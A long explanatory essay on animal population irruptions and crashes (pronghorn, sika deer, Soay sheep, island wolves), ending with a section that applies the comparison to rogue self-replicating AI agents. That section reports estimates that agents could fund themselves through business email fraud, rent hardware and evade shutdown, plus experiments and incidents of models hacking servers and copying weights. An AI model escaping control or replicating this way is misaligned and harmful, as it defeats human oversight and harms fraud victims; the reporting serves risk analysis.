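The sample of herds may also be biased, because researchers are more likely to study and publish a dramatic collapse than a herd that levels off. Forsyth and Caley knew of other apparent irruptions, including those of reindeer on St. Matthew and South Georgia, but excluded them because each had too few data points. Their criteria reduce the bias, but the sample still omits uneventful herds that nobody counted for decades.

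Some herds fit neither kind of model. Forsyth describes an Australian experiment in which a researcher removed feral goats from one semi-arid area and compared the population's recovery with an undisturbed population nearby. Both the theta-logistic and the delayed logistic fitted poorly, possibly because the weather was so variable or the removals were too small to produce a clear recovery.

### Yellowstone's pronghorn

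A longer record can show whether the same herd behaves consistently. White, Bruggeman and Garrott (2007), in *Irruptive population dynamics in Yellowstone pronghorn*, analyzed 89 years of counts and removals of pronghorn, a grazer native to the park.

| Period | What happened | Pronghorn |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–46 | growth slowed above 600; Leopold model fits | up to about 700 |
| 1947–66 | managers removed more than 1,100 | about 700 to 150 |
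| 1967–81 | no removals, little growth | 100 to 190 |
| 1982–91 | rapid growth; Caughley model fits, with a one-year lag | up to about 600 |
| 1992–95 | steep fall | down to 235 |
| 1996–2006 | roughly steady | 196 to 235 |

The herd's boom after 1981 and fall after 1991 match the irruption pattern, and the herd then settled well below its peak. But none of the models would have predicted that it would hardly grow for 15 years after the removals ended, because a herd far below its limit should grow quickly. White and colleagues conclude that an irruption begins when food and weather become favorable, which makes its timing hard to forecast.

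White and colleagues suspect that the pronghorn herd shrank because sagebrush, an important winter food, had become scarce. Elk and mule deer were eating it too, so the pronghorn may have suffered from an overshoot they only partly caused. The herd fell from about 600 to 235 over four years, an average decline of about 21% a year. White and colleagues call this a crash, but it meets the 30% definition only if one of those years was much worse than the others.

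### A second peak higher than the first

The sika deer of Nakanoshima, an island of 5.2 square kilometers in a lake in northern Japan, reached a second peak 1.6 times as high as their first, although the standard account predicts that a herd will never regain its first peak because it has damaged its range. *Impact of population irruption of sika deer on vegetation and feedback effects* (Kaji and Miyaki, 2013) gives a first peak of 52.5 deer per square kilometer in 1984 and a second of 83.5 in 2001, or about 270 and 430 animals. *Demographic analysis of the irruptive dynamics of an introduced sika deer population* (2018), which reconstructed 35 years of the herd's history from the ages of deer found dead, also found two crashes and a higher second peak.

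The deer eliminated the island's dwarf bamboo during the first irruption and its plum yew during the second. *Effects of diet change on the irruptive population dynamics of sika deer* (Matsuda, Konno and Kaji, 2012) reports that the deer turned to plants they had previously avoided after the first crash. Fallen leaves eventually became an important food in every season.

The herd had moved from lichen, which it could use up, to fallen leaves, which arrived each year however many deer there were. Deer can't reach most of the canopy, so eating this year's leaves doesn't reduce next year's supply. Forsyth makes the same point about deer in New Zealand forests. In the long run, deer could still reduce the supply by killing the saplings that would replace old trees.

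The later herd grew more slowly but had a higher carrying capacity. In the *Demographic analysis*, deer density accounted for 62% of the variation in population change during the first irruption and crash, and snow accounted for 12%. Afterwards, density accounted for 24% and snow for less than 1%. So the first crash on Nakanoshima had much more to do with crowding than with winter weather, at least as measured by snow depth.

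From 2008 to 2012 the island held 45 to 59 deer per square kilometer, about the same density as before the first crash. The deer were surviving on poor food and had become smaller, maturing later and raising fewer calves. Ueno, Iijima and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness of adult female survival maintains a high-density sika deer population*, suggest that steady survival among adult females helped keep the density high. They conclude that without predators or hunters, the herd could not limit itself in time to prevent irreversible damage to the plants.

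### Tests on many populations

The largest later test mostly concerns native mammals recovering in parts of Australia where managers have suppressed foxes, which had held down the numbers of many species. Duncan, Dexter and colleagues (2020), in *Eruptive dynamics are common in managed mammal populations*, analyzed 169 populations of 20 species after fox control, using records of 7.6 to 29 years. In 44 populations (26%), numbers grew exponentially to a peak and then declined.

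*The dynamics of population release*, an earlier conference paper by the same team (Duncan, Dexter and colleagues, 2018), reported irruption in a higher share of populations, more than a third of over 100 records. Those records included plant-eaters introduced around the world as well as the Australian populations, which may explain part of the difference. In both papers, many populations irrupted but most did not.

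These percentages do not transfer directly to reindeer or deer on untouched land. The 2020 study added seven relocated herds of hoofed animals, but only to its analysis of populations that had irrupted, so they can't show what share of such herds irrupt. Many of the Australian mammals were returning to places where their species already lived, so there was less reason to expect a large store of uneaten food. Some of the records may also have ended before a slow-growing population peaked.

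Random variation can inflate the figures. *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* (2017) used simulated data to examine a common measure of collapse, the decline from the highest observed count. Suppose a herd stays at 100 animals and its yearly counts have a typical error of 20. Among twenty counts, the highest will usually be near 137 and the lowest near 63. If the low count follows the high one, the herd seems to have lost more than half its animals, although its size has not changed. Comparing whole growth curves, as Forsyth and Caley did, is less vulnerable to this error.

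### What to expect of a new introduction

Many introduced populations die out before they can overshoot. In New Zealand, releases of fewer than about six hoofed animals usually failed, and Forsyth reports a similar threshold in the Australian state of Victoria. Studies of irruptions include only the herds that survived this stage.

Among the survivors, the type of food probably matters most. All five newly introduced herds in Forsyth and Caley's test shrank substantially after their first peak. If a herd arrives where plants have accumulated for decades and regrow slowly, and it has no predators and nowhere else to go, a large decline is the outcome to plan for. A large decline is much less likely where the animals have little effect on their food supply. In an Australian field experiment with feral pigs, neither the pasture nor the pigs' growth rate declined as pig density rose. The pigs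 were relatively scarce and inefficient grazers, so other factors controlled how much food there was.

A decline is a safer prediction than a crash within a single year. The Swiss ibex fell from 280 in 1963 to 128 in 1970, a loss of 54% that averages about 11% a year. No study has followed a complete list of introductions regardless of how they turned out, so there is no reliable figure for the chance of a decline or a crash.

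The timing of the peak is somewhat easier to predict. Duncan and colleagues found that populations of heavier, slower-breeding species took longer to peak. The reindeer on St. George peaked after 11 years, and the ibex after 43. So twenty years of steady growth in a slow-breeding herd is not evidence that it will level off.

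## The Soay sheep of St Kilda, which crash repeatedly and recover

Soay sheep are a small, ancient breed that lives wild on St Kilda, a group of islands about 180 kilometers off the west coast of Scotland. The last residents of Hirta, the largest island, left in 1930. Two years later, people moved 107 sheep there from the neighboring island of Soay. *Stability and Instability in Ungulate Populations* (Clutton-Brock, Illius and colleagues, 1997) reports that the flock grew to about 500 by 1939 and 1,114 by 1952. Since then it has repeatedly crashed and grown back within a few years, losing more than half of its animals in the worst winters.

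Observers have counted the sheep on the whole island by the same method in most years since 1952, according to the St Kilda Soay Sheep Project's *History*. In 1985 the biologists Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon began tagging all the sheep in Village Bay, where about a third of the flock lives, to follow each animal from birth to death. Researchers therefore know the age and sex of each tagged sheep that entered a winter and whether it survived.

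### How the flock outgrows its winter food

The ewes mate in November and give birth in April, just before the grass starts to grow quickly. Their lambs begin to graze within days and need little milk by June, so the ewes can fatten up while food is plentiful. By August, ewes that raised a lamb weigh at least as much as those that did not. About 80% of adult ewes breed each year, however crowded the island is, and many females have their first lamb at twelve months. The flock can grow by more than 60% in one summer, according to *Population dynamics in Soay sheep* (Clutton-Brock, Grenfell and colleagues, 2003).

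In winter the sheep depend mostly on grass left from the summer. If there are too many sheep, the grass runs short before spring, and in a crash year they lose up to 30% of their weight between January and March. Lambs usually starve first, then young and adult males, then adult ewes. Rams are vulnerable because they eat little and use up their fat during the mating season.

Crowding reduces births mainly in the spring after a crash, when the surviving ewes are thin. This slows the recovery but doesn't make the crash smaller. By then there can be eight or nine adult females for every male, but enough rams survive for the flock to grow again, unlike on St. Matthew, where the last reindeer apparently included no fertile male.

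### When more sheep in autumn means fewer in spring

Clutton-Brock and Albon's team traced the changes in flock size to winter deaths in 1991. In their 1997 paper, Clutton-Brock and colleagues described how survival falls with crowding, using this equation:

S = d/(1 + (aN)^b)

S is the share of animals that survive, d is the share that would survive without crowding, and N is the number of females over a year old in Village Bay the previous summer. When N reaches 1/a, survival is half of d. The exponent b sets how abruptly survival falls as N grows. If b is above 1, survival eventually falls so fast that a larger flock leaves fewer survivors than a smaller one, which ecologists call overcompensating mortality.

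The table applies the fitted values for 1985 to 1993. The third column assumes that yearling ewes survive at the adult rate.

| Ewes in summer | Adult ewes surviving | Ewes left in spring | Adult rams surviving | Male lambs surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 89% | 143 | 84% | 87% |
| 180 | 79% | 142 | 56% | 25% |
| 200 | 62% | 124 | 25% | 2% |
| 220 | 42% | 93 | 9% | under 1% |

A summer population of 220 ewes leaves 49 fewer alive in spring than a population of 180 does. The fitted value of b, which measures how sharply survival falls as the population grows, is 8.9 for adult ewes and 28.7 for male lambs. In most insect populations it is no higher than about 5. The exact values for the sheep are uncertain because they come from only a few winters.

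The red deer on Rum, which also live without large predators, show that such crashes are not inevitable. Hinds first give birth at three or four years old, almost never have twins and nurse their calves until autumn or later. Many are too thin to conceive again that year, so births fall as soon as the herd becomes more crowded. The herd can grow by at most 20% in a breeding season, and its size varied by less than 20% between 1980 and 1994.

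In a model by Clutton-Brock and colleagues, reducing the sheep's fertility by 10% was enough to stop the cycle of growth and crashes. The deer's fertility would have had to triple to start such a cycle.

### Why grass allows repeated crashes

On Hirta the flock overshoots its winter food supply, but the grass grows back the next summer. Plant growth was not significantly lower in the years before crashes, so even a very large flock did not seriously reduce the following year's supply. *The dynamics of vegetation grazed by a food-limited population of Soay sheep* (2021) reports that grazing affected the most productive grasslands most, but the plants there can replace lost leaves fastest.

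The flock's breeding rate therefore sets the minimum time between crashes. Suppose a crash leaves 700 sheep and another becomes likely once the flock reaches about 1,170. The flock grows by an average of 26% a year when numbers are low, so it would need three breeding seasons to reach that size. This matches the record from 1985 to 2002, when years of heavy losses came three or four years apart.

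Sheep that survive a crash on Hirta have fresh grass within a few months, but lichen recovers much more slowly than reindeer can breed. St. Matthew was still missing most of its lichen 41 years after the crash, so a new herd could not have repeated the first one's growth on the same food.

The difference also shows in how many animals each island can feed. In 2021 Hirta had about 330 sheep per square kilometer, while St. Matthew's reindeer peaked at 18 per square kilometer. A reindeer weighs several times as much as a Soay ewe, which explains only part of the gap.

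### Separating crowding from weather

In the winter of 1997–98, Hirta had 1,751 sheep, an unusually large number, yet fewer than 10% died. The next winter was much wetter and windier, and about half of the sheep in Village Bay died. Rain soaks their fleeces, so they burn more energy to keep warm, and in gales they shelter instead of grazing.

The comparison suggests that weather made the difference but doesn't prove it, because the flock was probably even larger by the second winter. Few sheep had died in the first winter, and more lambs were born the following spring.

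More winters make it possible to separate the two effects. A simple statistical model of survival might be:

ln(s/(1 − s)) = A − BN − CW

Here s is the share of sheep that survive a winter, N is the number of sheep and W is how stormy the winter is. B measures the effect of crowding and C the effect of storms, while A sets survival without either. A single winter, like that of the one die-off on St. Matthew, gives one equation with three unknowns, so very different values of B and C fit equally well. Hirta has had crowded winters with mild weather and crowded winters with storms, as well as winters with few sheep. The sheep don't affect the weather, so researchers can compare winters with similar numbers but different weather, and winters with similar weather but different numbers.

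In 1998 Bryan Grenfell and colleagues used counts from 1955 onward to fit separate equations for small and large flocks. Clutton-Brock and colleagues report that the dividing line was about 1,170 sheep. The flock nearly always grew when it was below that size, but when it was larger it shrank by an average of 19% a year, though it could hold steady or grow if the winter was mild.

Grenfell's team also looked at a flock of a different breed on Boreray, an island more than six kilometers from Hirta. Observers had counted that flock about every other year since 1955. Its numbers rose and fell with those of Hirta's flock, with a correlation of 0.685 (1 would be a perfect match). Shared weather is the likely reason, since the sheep can't cross between the islands.

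The weather on the two islands must match even more closely than the flock sizes do. Crowding can make the flock sizes diverge, because the same storm may kill many sheep on an island above its threshold and few on an island below it. March gales and April temperatures explained only about 30% of the correlation, so Grenfell's team had not identified most of the weather effects involved.

### The same winter can have different effects

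Coulson, Catchpole and colleagues showed in *Age, sex, density, winter weather, and population crashes in Soay sheep* (2001) that two flocks of the same size can fare differently in the same weather, because sheep of different ages and sexes respond differently to crowding and weather. At the rates in the table above, with 180 ewes in the bay, about 10 of every 50 adult ewes would die, compared with 37 of every 50 male lambs.

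Crowding affected lamb survival more than weather did, while weather mattered more for yearlings and adults. Deaths among female lambs and males depended on the weather from December to March, while deaths among ewes in their prime depended more on rain in February and March. A crash kills many of the old and weak sheep, which makes heavy losses less likely the next winter.

Models that treated all sheep alike explained little more than 20% of the variation in flock size. Including age and sex raised this to nearly 90%. Some of that gain may come from the extra adjustable values, so the models may not forecast future crashes as accurately. But the improvement is large, and the tagged sheep provide direct evidence that death rates differ by age and sex.

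The St Kilda Soay Sheep Project's *Population Ecology* concludes that a crash requires both a large flock and bad weather. This is much stronger evidence for the combined explanation than the St. Matthew die-off could provide, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed on St. Matthew, where the animals, the food and the winters were different.

### Worms make hunger worse

Crowding increases both the competition for food and the number of worms in the sheep's guts. More sheep leave more worm eggs on the pasture, so each animal swallows more larvae as it grazes. *Local and global density have distinct and parasite-dependent effects on infection* (2025) describes strongyle worms as the most harmful of the sheep's parasites.

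In experiments in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Frances Gulland and colleagues removed the worms from some sheep in the summer and early winter before a crash. The treated sheep were more likely to survive than the untreated sheep. Both groups faced the same winter on the same island, so weather and the overall food supply can't explain the difference.

Parasitic worms and hunger probably combine to kill the sheep. Those that died in late winter had almost no fat left, which points to starvation, but sheep with fewer worms could evidently survive longer on the same food. Parasites therefore contribute to some of the deaths attributed to crowding in a model.

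### Smaller swings in recent counts

The flock has grown over the long term, and its lowest counts have risen most. Between 1985 and 2000 it ranged from 663 to 2,022 sheep. *T-helper cell phenotypes are repeatable, positively correlated, and associated with helminth infection* (2025) gives a current range of about 1,300 to 2,100. A fall from the top to the bottom of the current range would be about 38%, compared with 67% for the earlier range.

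The table shows some of the August counts by the St Kilda Soay Sheep Project (2024).

| Summer | Sheep | Change from the previous summer |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1,996 | – |
| 2005 | 1,362 | −32% |
| 2015 | 1,914 | – |
| 2016 | 1,701 | −11% |
| 2020 | 1,379 | – |
| 2021 | 2,132 | +55% |
| 2022 | 1,700 | −20% |
| 2023 | 1,854 | +9% |

Of these years, only 2005 meets the 30% definition of a crash. But changes in the August count understate deaths, because each count includes that spring's lambs. In 2016 the St Kilda Soay Sheep Project counted 642 lambs and 1,059 older sheep. If the counts were complete, about 45% of the sheep alive the previous August had died, although the total fell by only 11%. The same calculation from the project's 2023 count suggests that about 29% of the flock died, even though the total grew that year. So smaller swings in the total don't show that winter deaths have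 become rare.

The most extreme losses seem to have become less common. In 2023 a University of Edinburgh spokesperson said that annual mortality in the study area had not reached 70% for many years, according to a briefing for the Scottish Parliament. It is less clear whether crashes have become less frequent.

One likely reason for the larger flock is that the island produces more food. *Plant community-specific greening patterns predict population size increases in a temperate herbivore* (Pakeman, Stevenson and Pilkington, 2024) used satellite images to track plant growth and found that it had increased along with the flock. Two trends that rise for decades can match by chance, but the explanation is plausible because more grazing alone should have reduced the vegetation.

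The sheep have also become smaller, so each probably needs less food. The St Kilda Soay Sheep Project attributes the smaller size to a changing climate that lets more small animals survive the winter. *Unpacking multi-trophic herbivore-grass-endophyte interactions* reports that crashes now become likely at a larger flock size than the former threshold of roughly 1,200.

In February 2026 the National Trust for Scotland announced a review of how it manages the sheep (*St Kilda sheep review underway*). Two vets have campaigned for people to intervene, and one wants to remove a small number of sheep each year, according to the BBC's *New call to stop rare sheep breed 'starving to death'*.

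Removing a few sheep each year might spread the deaths more evenly across years without preventing many of them. In the 1997 model, 10% lower fertility stopped the crashes. For the 2023 flock, that would mean about 65 fewer lambs. But a flock of constant size still loses as many sheep each year as it gains. If the flock kept growing at its earlier rate of 26%, people would have to remove about 300 sheep a year to hold it just below the old threshold of 1,170.

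## Wolves on two Alaskan islands after the deer ran out

A predator can exhaust its food more easily than the sheep on Hirta can, because fewer prey produce fewer young, whereas grass grows back every summer however much the sheep ate the year before. On each of two islands in southeastern Alaska, a few wolves multiplied to 13 within about four years and nearly eliminated the deer. By 1968, only one wolf was left on Coronation Island. The wolves on Pleasant Island switched to sea otters and kept breeding.

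### Coronation Island

Coronation Island is 73 square kilometers of forest and cliffs on the outer edge of the Alexander Archipelago. Before 1960 it had many small black-tailed deer and no wolves or bears. David Klein, who also surveyed St. Matthew, suspected that a shortage of food kept the deer small. Adult deer weighed 37% more on an island 120 kilometers to the east that had wolves. A later estimate put the Coronation herd at 425 to 572 animals.

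State biologists wanted to see how wolves would affect such a herd and its plants. In October 1960 they released two males and two females from a litter they had raised in captivity. A fisherman shot both females the following July, but at least one pup survived. The biologists added a wild female in April 1963. Klein reports in *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska* that there were at least seven wolves in August 1963 and 13 in July 1964.

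The deer herd was the wolves' stock, and the fawns that survived each year were its regrowth. Suppose each wolf kills 20 deer a year, and the herd would grow by 30% a year without wolves. A herd of 500 then adds 150 deer a year, enough to feed seven wolves. A pack of 13 kills 260 a year, so the herd falls to 390 after one year, 247 after two and 61 after three. It can then add only 18 deer a year, and the pack kills the last of them in the fourth year.

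The real herd also shrank quickly. By July 1964 the biologists rarely saw deer, though they still found tracks all over the island. A year later, the only fresh tracks were on the steep southern slopes and the higher peaks, where rough ground and dense vegetation gave deer the best chance of escape. Of the 13 carcasses examined in 1964, 12 had fatty marrow, so hunger was not killing the deer. Before the wolves came, deer that died on the island usually had no fat in their marrow.

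The table shows the percentage of wolf droppings that contained each kind of food.

| Date | Droppings | Deer | Seal | Birds | Marine invertebrates | Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 146 | 78 | 43 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1963 | 45 | 89 | 53 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1964 | 77 | 95 | 32 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1965 | 213 | 97 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| February 1966 | 110 | 53 | 18 | 30 | 28 | 10 |
| 1967 | 44 | 0 | 57 | 25 | 23 | 0 |

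Almost every wolf dropping from 1965 contained deer, although few deer were left by then. Someone studying only the wolves' diet would have had no reason to expect a collapse. The biologists estimated ten wolves in August 1965 but found signs of only three in February 1966. This 70% loss in six months easily counts as a crash. Two wolves remained in May 1967 and one, a female, in December 1968. A survey in 1983 found none.

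Six of the droppings from February 1966 contained only wolf remains. Wolves swallow their own hair when they groom, which could explain a little wolf hair in a dropping but probably not a whole dropping of wolf remains. The wolves were probably eating other wolves, though those may have already been dead. It is unclear how early this began, because Klein reports wolf hair in 75% of the 1965 droppings in the text but 7% in the table.

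Starvation probably caused the collapse, but there is little direct evidence. In February 1966 the biologists caught two of the three remaining wolves. One had tried to raid their meat cooler and weighed only 24 kilograms. The other weighed 37 kilograms and was in excellent condition. Klein describes no carcasses that would show how the seven missing wolves died.

Deer were still plentiful on the Spanish Islands, 900 meters away across open water, but no wolf is known to have crossed. On Coronation, the few surviving deer did not recover while the last wolves were alive. After the wolves were gone, the herd grew back to nearly 400 by the 1980s, according to Roffler, Eriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a marine keystone predator transforms terrestrial predator–prey dynamics*.

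### Pleasant Island

Pleasant Island covers about 50 square kilometers and lies 1.5 kilometers from the mainland near Glacier Bay. Deer had lived there for about a century when wolves settled in 2013. The table follows a timeline in *Wolves, otters, ungulates, and a promising path for ecology* (Pringle, 2023), a commentary on Roffler and colleagues' study. The last two columns give each animal's share of the prey DNA in wolf droppings.

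| Year | Deer | Wolves, at least | Droppings | Deer DNA | Sea otter DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about 75 | 2 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | about 40 | 3 | 3 | 98% | under 2% |
| 2016 | about 12 | 10 | 18 | 30% | over 50% |
| 2017 | – | 13 | 64 | 7% | about 70% |
| 2018 | no sign | – | 30 | 0% | about 65% |
| 2019–21 | no sign in 2021 | 5 to 8 | 133 | 2–4% | about 70% |

The deer numbers come from surveys of deer droppings. The number of droppings fell by 72% between 2015 and 2016, and the 2018 and 2021 surveys found none, for the first time in almost 30 years of monitoring. A few deer must have survived or arrived later, because wolf droppings still contained traces of deer DNA.

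The deer herd averaged about 125 animals between 1990 and 2005. Pringle thinks heavy snow and hunting may have weakened the herd before the wolves reduced it. But the winters after 2015 were mild, and from 2014 on hunters took only about one deer a year. Roffler and colleagues also built a population model in which the wolves' likely kills were enough to produce the observed decline.

### How the researchers identified the new diet

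Roffler and colleagues extracted DNA from each wolf dropping, copied a short piece that all vertebrates have, and compared it with a reference library. This method misses clams and crabs, which are not vertebrates. It also can't detect cannibalism, because every dropping contains DNA from the wolf that left it.

Deer fell from 75% of the wolves' diet in 2015 to 7% in 2017, while sea otters rose from 25% to 57%. These percentages are from the researchers' main measure, which is how often each animal appeared as a share of all the prey they identified. The 2015 figures are much less reliable than the 2017 ones because they rest on only three droppings, all of which contained deer and one of which also contained otter.

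Fourteen samples of wolf hair provided a separate check. Food from the sea contains more of the heavier forms of carbon and nitrogen, which end up in the hair of the animals that eat it. Based on the hair, deer made up about 85% of the wolves' diet in 2015, 90% in 2016 and 1% in 2017. Hair reflects the diet during the months when it grew, which may be why it showed the switch later than the droppings did. From 2017 on, the estimated share of sea otter was 87% to 97%. That is probably too high, because the calculation included only otter, deer and harbor seal, and left out fish and the birds and other prey that eat fish.

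GPS collars recorded no wolves swimming between the island and the mainland, where they could have hunted moose. DNA from droppings identified 19 wolves on the island and 42 on the mainland, with none in both places. Researchers also used the collars to find 11 freshly killed otters in two searches that each lasted a month, so the wolves were hunting otters as well as scavenging dead ones. By January 2026 researchers had found 76 otters killed by wolves on the island and the nearby mainland, according to the Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Region I Predator-Prey Research* (2026).

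### The pack since the deer disappeared

The wolves kept eating otters after the first study ended. Eriksson, Roffler and colleagues analyzed droppings collected up to 2022 and found that the wolves' diet was 63% sea otter and 12% seabirds (*The origin, connectivity, and individual specialization of island wolves after deer extirpation*, 2024). Food from the sea made up 83% of the total.

Even with otters to eat, the pack shrank from at least 13 wolves in 2017 to between five and eight in 2019–21. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that deer with no experience of wolves may have made the large early litters possible. Trappers also contributed to the decline by killing eight of the 20 wolves the researchers identified, including both founders. A daughter of the founders then bred with a male that had probably swum over from the mainland in 2019.

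The daughter died in November 2020. The Alaska Department of Fish and Game's *Predation patterns and foraging ecology of wolves in Southeast Alaska* (2021) attributed her death to natural causes. According to bioGraphic's *Mercury Rising* (2025), she was emaciated and had the highest level of mercury ever recorded in a wolf. The island's wolves ate sea otters, which accumulate mercury from their food, and had 278 times as much mercury as wolves in Alaska's interior. Nobody has shown that mercury killed any of them, and the University of Calgary's *Coastal Alaska wolves exposed to high mercury concentrations from eating sea otters* (2025) calls the cause of her death unclear. But mercury can impair reproduction in mammals, which would matter a great deal in such a small pack.

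The pack survived the loss of the deer but may not last. Eriksson and colleagues knew of three wolves still alive when their study ended in 2022, and a moose killed one of them in 2023. In December 2025, bioGraphic still described the pack as living on the island but gave no count.

### Why one pack collapsed and the other did not

| | Coronation Island | Pleasant Island |
|---|---|---|
| Area in square kilometers | 73 | about 50 |
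| First wolves | 4 in 1960 | 2 in 2013 |
| Deer at the start | 425 to 572 | about 75 |
| Peak number of wolves | 13 in 1964 | at least 13 in 2017 |
| Refuges for deer | steep slopes and high peaks | few |
| Main food after deer | seals, birds, shellfish, rodents | sea otters |
| Wolves after the peak | 3 after 19 months, 1 after four years | 5 to 8 after two to four years |
| Deer later on | nearly 400 by the 1980s | almost none by 2021 |

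The Coronation wolves had the larger island and started with at least five times as many deer, so neither area nor initial food supply explains why their pack collapsed first. Island size can still matter on a larger scale. Klein concluded that Coronation was too small to sustain both wolves and deer. Wolves on Isle Royale in Lake Superior, which covers 535 square kilometers, lived mainly on moose for nearly 70 years.

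Roffler and colleagues think the main difference was the sea otters. Hunters had eliminated otters around Coronation long before the wolves arrived, and the otter population had not yet recovered. The Coronation wolves found other food from the sea, and in 1967 more than half of their droppings contained seal. But only two wolves were left by then, and seals came ashore only occasionally. Around Pleasant Island, otters were plentiful in every season.

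Otters also help explain the pack's growth on Pleasant Island. In 2016 the island had at least ten wolves and only about 12 deer, so deer alone could hardly have fed the pack as it grew to 13 the next year.

This comparison has only one island of each kind, so other differences could also have mattered. Coronation is more exposed to the open ocean, and no wolf arrived there on its own. On Pleasant Island, the new male helped the pack keep breeding. But he arrived two years after otters had become the main food, so his arrival can't explain how the pack survived until then.

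### When a second food prevents a crash

A simple pair of equations shows what the second food has to provide:

dW/dt = W(bD + s − m)

dD/dt = D(r[1 − D/K] − aW)

W is the number of wolves, and D is the number of deer they can reach. Each deer adds b to the pack's yearly growth rate, other food adds s, and deaths subtract m. In the second equation, r and K are the deer's growth rate and carrying capacity, and a is the share of the deer that one wolf kills per year.

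The pack shrinks when the number of deer, D, is below (m − s)/b, where s is the contribution from other food. If m is 0.3 and b is 0.003, the pack needs 100 deer to hold steady without other food. It needs about 33 if s is 0.2, and none if s is 0.3.

The deer decline at any herd size if there are more than r/a wolves. If the herd can grow by at most 0.3 a year (r) and each wolf kills 5% of it a year (a), r/a is six, so seven wolves are enough to eliminate the herd. In practice s must fall as the pack grows, because each wolf gets a smaller share of the other food. Without deer, the pack settles at the size where s equals m. If that size is above r/a, the wolves persist and the deer can't return.

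So a population can use up almost all of one resource without crashing if another resource can support it and does not run out too. The sika deer on Nakanoshima met this condition when they switched to fallen leaves. The same condition would apply to AI agents that could switch from one source of computing power to another.

A depleted resource can fare worse when its consumer has a second food than when the consumer's population crashes. Deer and otters don't compete with each other, but more otters can feed more wolves, which then kill more deer. Ecologists call this apparent competition. The effect depends on timing, because rare prey can get a chance to recover if the predator switches to other food for part of the time. The Pleasant Island wolves could eat otters all year and still kill any deer they met.

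A refuge has the opposite effect. If wolves can't reach some of the deer, the wolves may starve while those deer are still alive. The surviving deer can then rebuild the herd, as they apparently did on Coronation Island.

Something similar may have happened on the Goose Islands in British Columbia, where wolves appeared in about 2007. *Comparing Historical and Contemporary Observations of Avian Fauna on the Yáláƛi* reports that deer have since become very scarce or disappeared, and that food from the sea probably sustained the wolves. Nobody tracked these wolves' diet as closely as on Pleasant Island.

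At the present rate of predation, the wolves on Pleasant Island are in no danger of running out of otters. Roffler and colleagues calculate that the pack needs about 90 adult otters a year, roughly 1% of the estimated 8,000 in Glacier Bay in 2018. But Pringle asks whether otters will learn to avoid the wolves. If they do, the wolves will have almost no deer to eat instead.

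## What a population of AI agents would live on

The wolves on Pleasant Island outlasted the deer because they had something else to eat. Whether AI agents could exhaust their supplies also depends on what those supplies are. A population of agents would need computing time, and either money or access to other people's machines to get it. Heavy use affects these three resources differently, and it can't deplete computing time the way grazing depletes lichen.

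### The scenario

An AI agent consists of a model and a smaller program that connects the model to tools such as a web browser. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the agent works only while a computer is running the model. In a scenario researchers call rogue replication, agents that no person or organization controls keep themselves running and start more copies without permission. Each copy needs a host machine, which is a computer that runs an agent or could run one.

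Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described one way an agent could obtain outside hardware in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The agent could move to hardware it paid for or used without the owner's knowledge, then take over more or find money to pay for more. Its developer could no longer switch it off.

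### METR's estimates from 2024

The best-known analysis of what such agents could live on is by METR (2024), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its researchers concluded that rogue agents might multiply until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. They had first thought that agents might struggle to earn money and to obtain AI chips without legal standing, but they found that neither problem was a decisive barrier.

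METR considered business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending payments, as a source of income. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR thought that agents could buy or rent chips in several ways, and that authorities would find it impractical to locate and shut down well-hidden groups of machines. Its researchers disagreed about whether agents with only the minimum abilities would reach a dangerous scale, meaning more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a common data-center chip.

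The income and hardware estimates are roughly consistent. If renting one H100 costs $2 an hour, 10,000 of them cost about $175 million a year, which income from the fraud could cover. But the income estimate assumes that agents could take a share of the market from the criminals already in it, and that businesses would not respond by checking payments more carefully.

### What has changed since 2024

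In 2024, no AI model had broken into another computer and set up a working copy of a model there without help. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (May 2026) showed that several could do this on test servers that the researchers had made easy to enter. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both were copying a different model, because they have no access to their own weights. A much smaller model that anyone can download copied itself in 33% of attempts. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

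In one test, the smaller model produced a chain of three copies on machines in different countries in under three hours, with each copy starting the next. The researchers had told it to spread, and they supplied every host machine, each with a data-center chip. So the experiment shows that a model can copy itself, but not that it could find enough suitable machines to support a population.

AI agents have also entered real systems without permission. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models entered the systems of three other organizations during tests. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that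 OpenAI's agents had done what they were trained to do, in an environment with very lax security. On that view, the OpenAI incident is evidence of poor containment more than of a tendency for agents to break free.

According to Wiblin, METR concluded in a May 2026 report that AI models could by then operate small rogue deployments inside the companies that built them. Such agents would run on their developer's computers, where staff who noticed them could shut them down. Nobody has reported a population that sustained itself on outside machines. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who wrote in October 2026, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

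In 2024, 27 nations named autonomous replication among the abilities that could pose severe risks. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has since removed it from the list of abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

### Computing time is occupied, not eaten

| Resource | What has built up | What renews it | Does use destroy it? |
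|---|---|---|---|
| Computing time | nothing, since unused time is lost | every working machine, every hour | no |
| Money | savings | income | yes, for the agents who spend it |
| Access to others' machines | weaknesses that nobody has repaired | new devices, new flaws, newly stolen passwords | only when someone discovers the use and makes a repair |

A machine supplies a fixed amount of computing time each hour, whether or not anyone uses it. An agent occupies the machine only while it runs. Apart from some wear on the hardware, heavy use today doesn't reduce the supply tomorrow. The fallen leaves that fed the deer on Nakanoshima and the protein that Nicholson gave his blowflies were similar resources.

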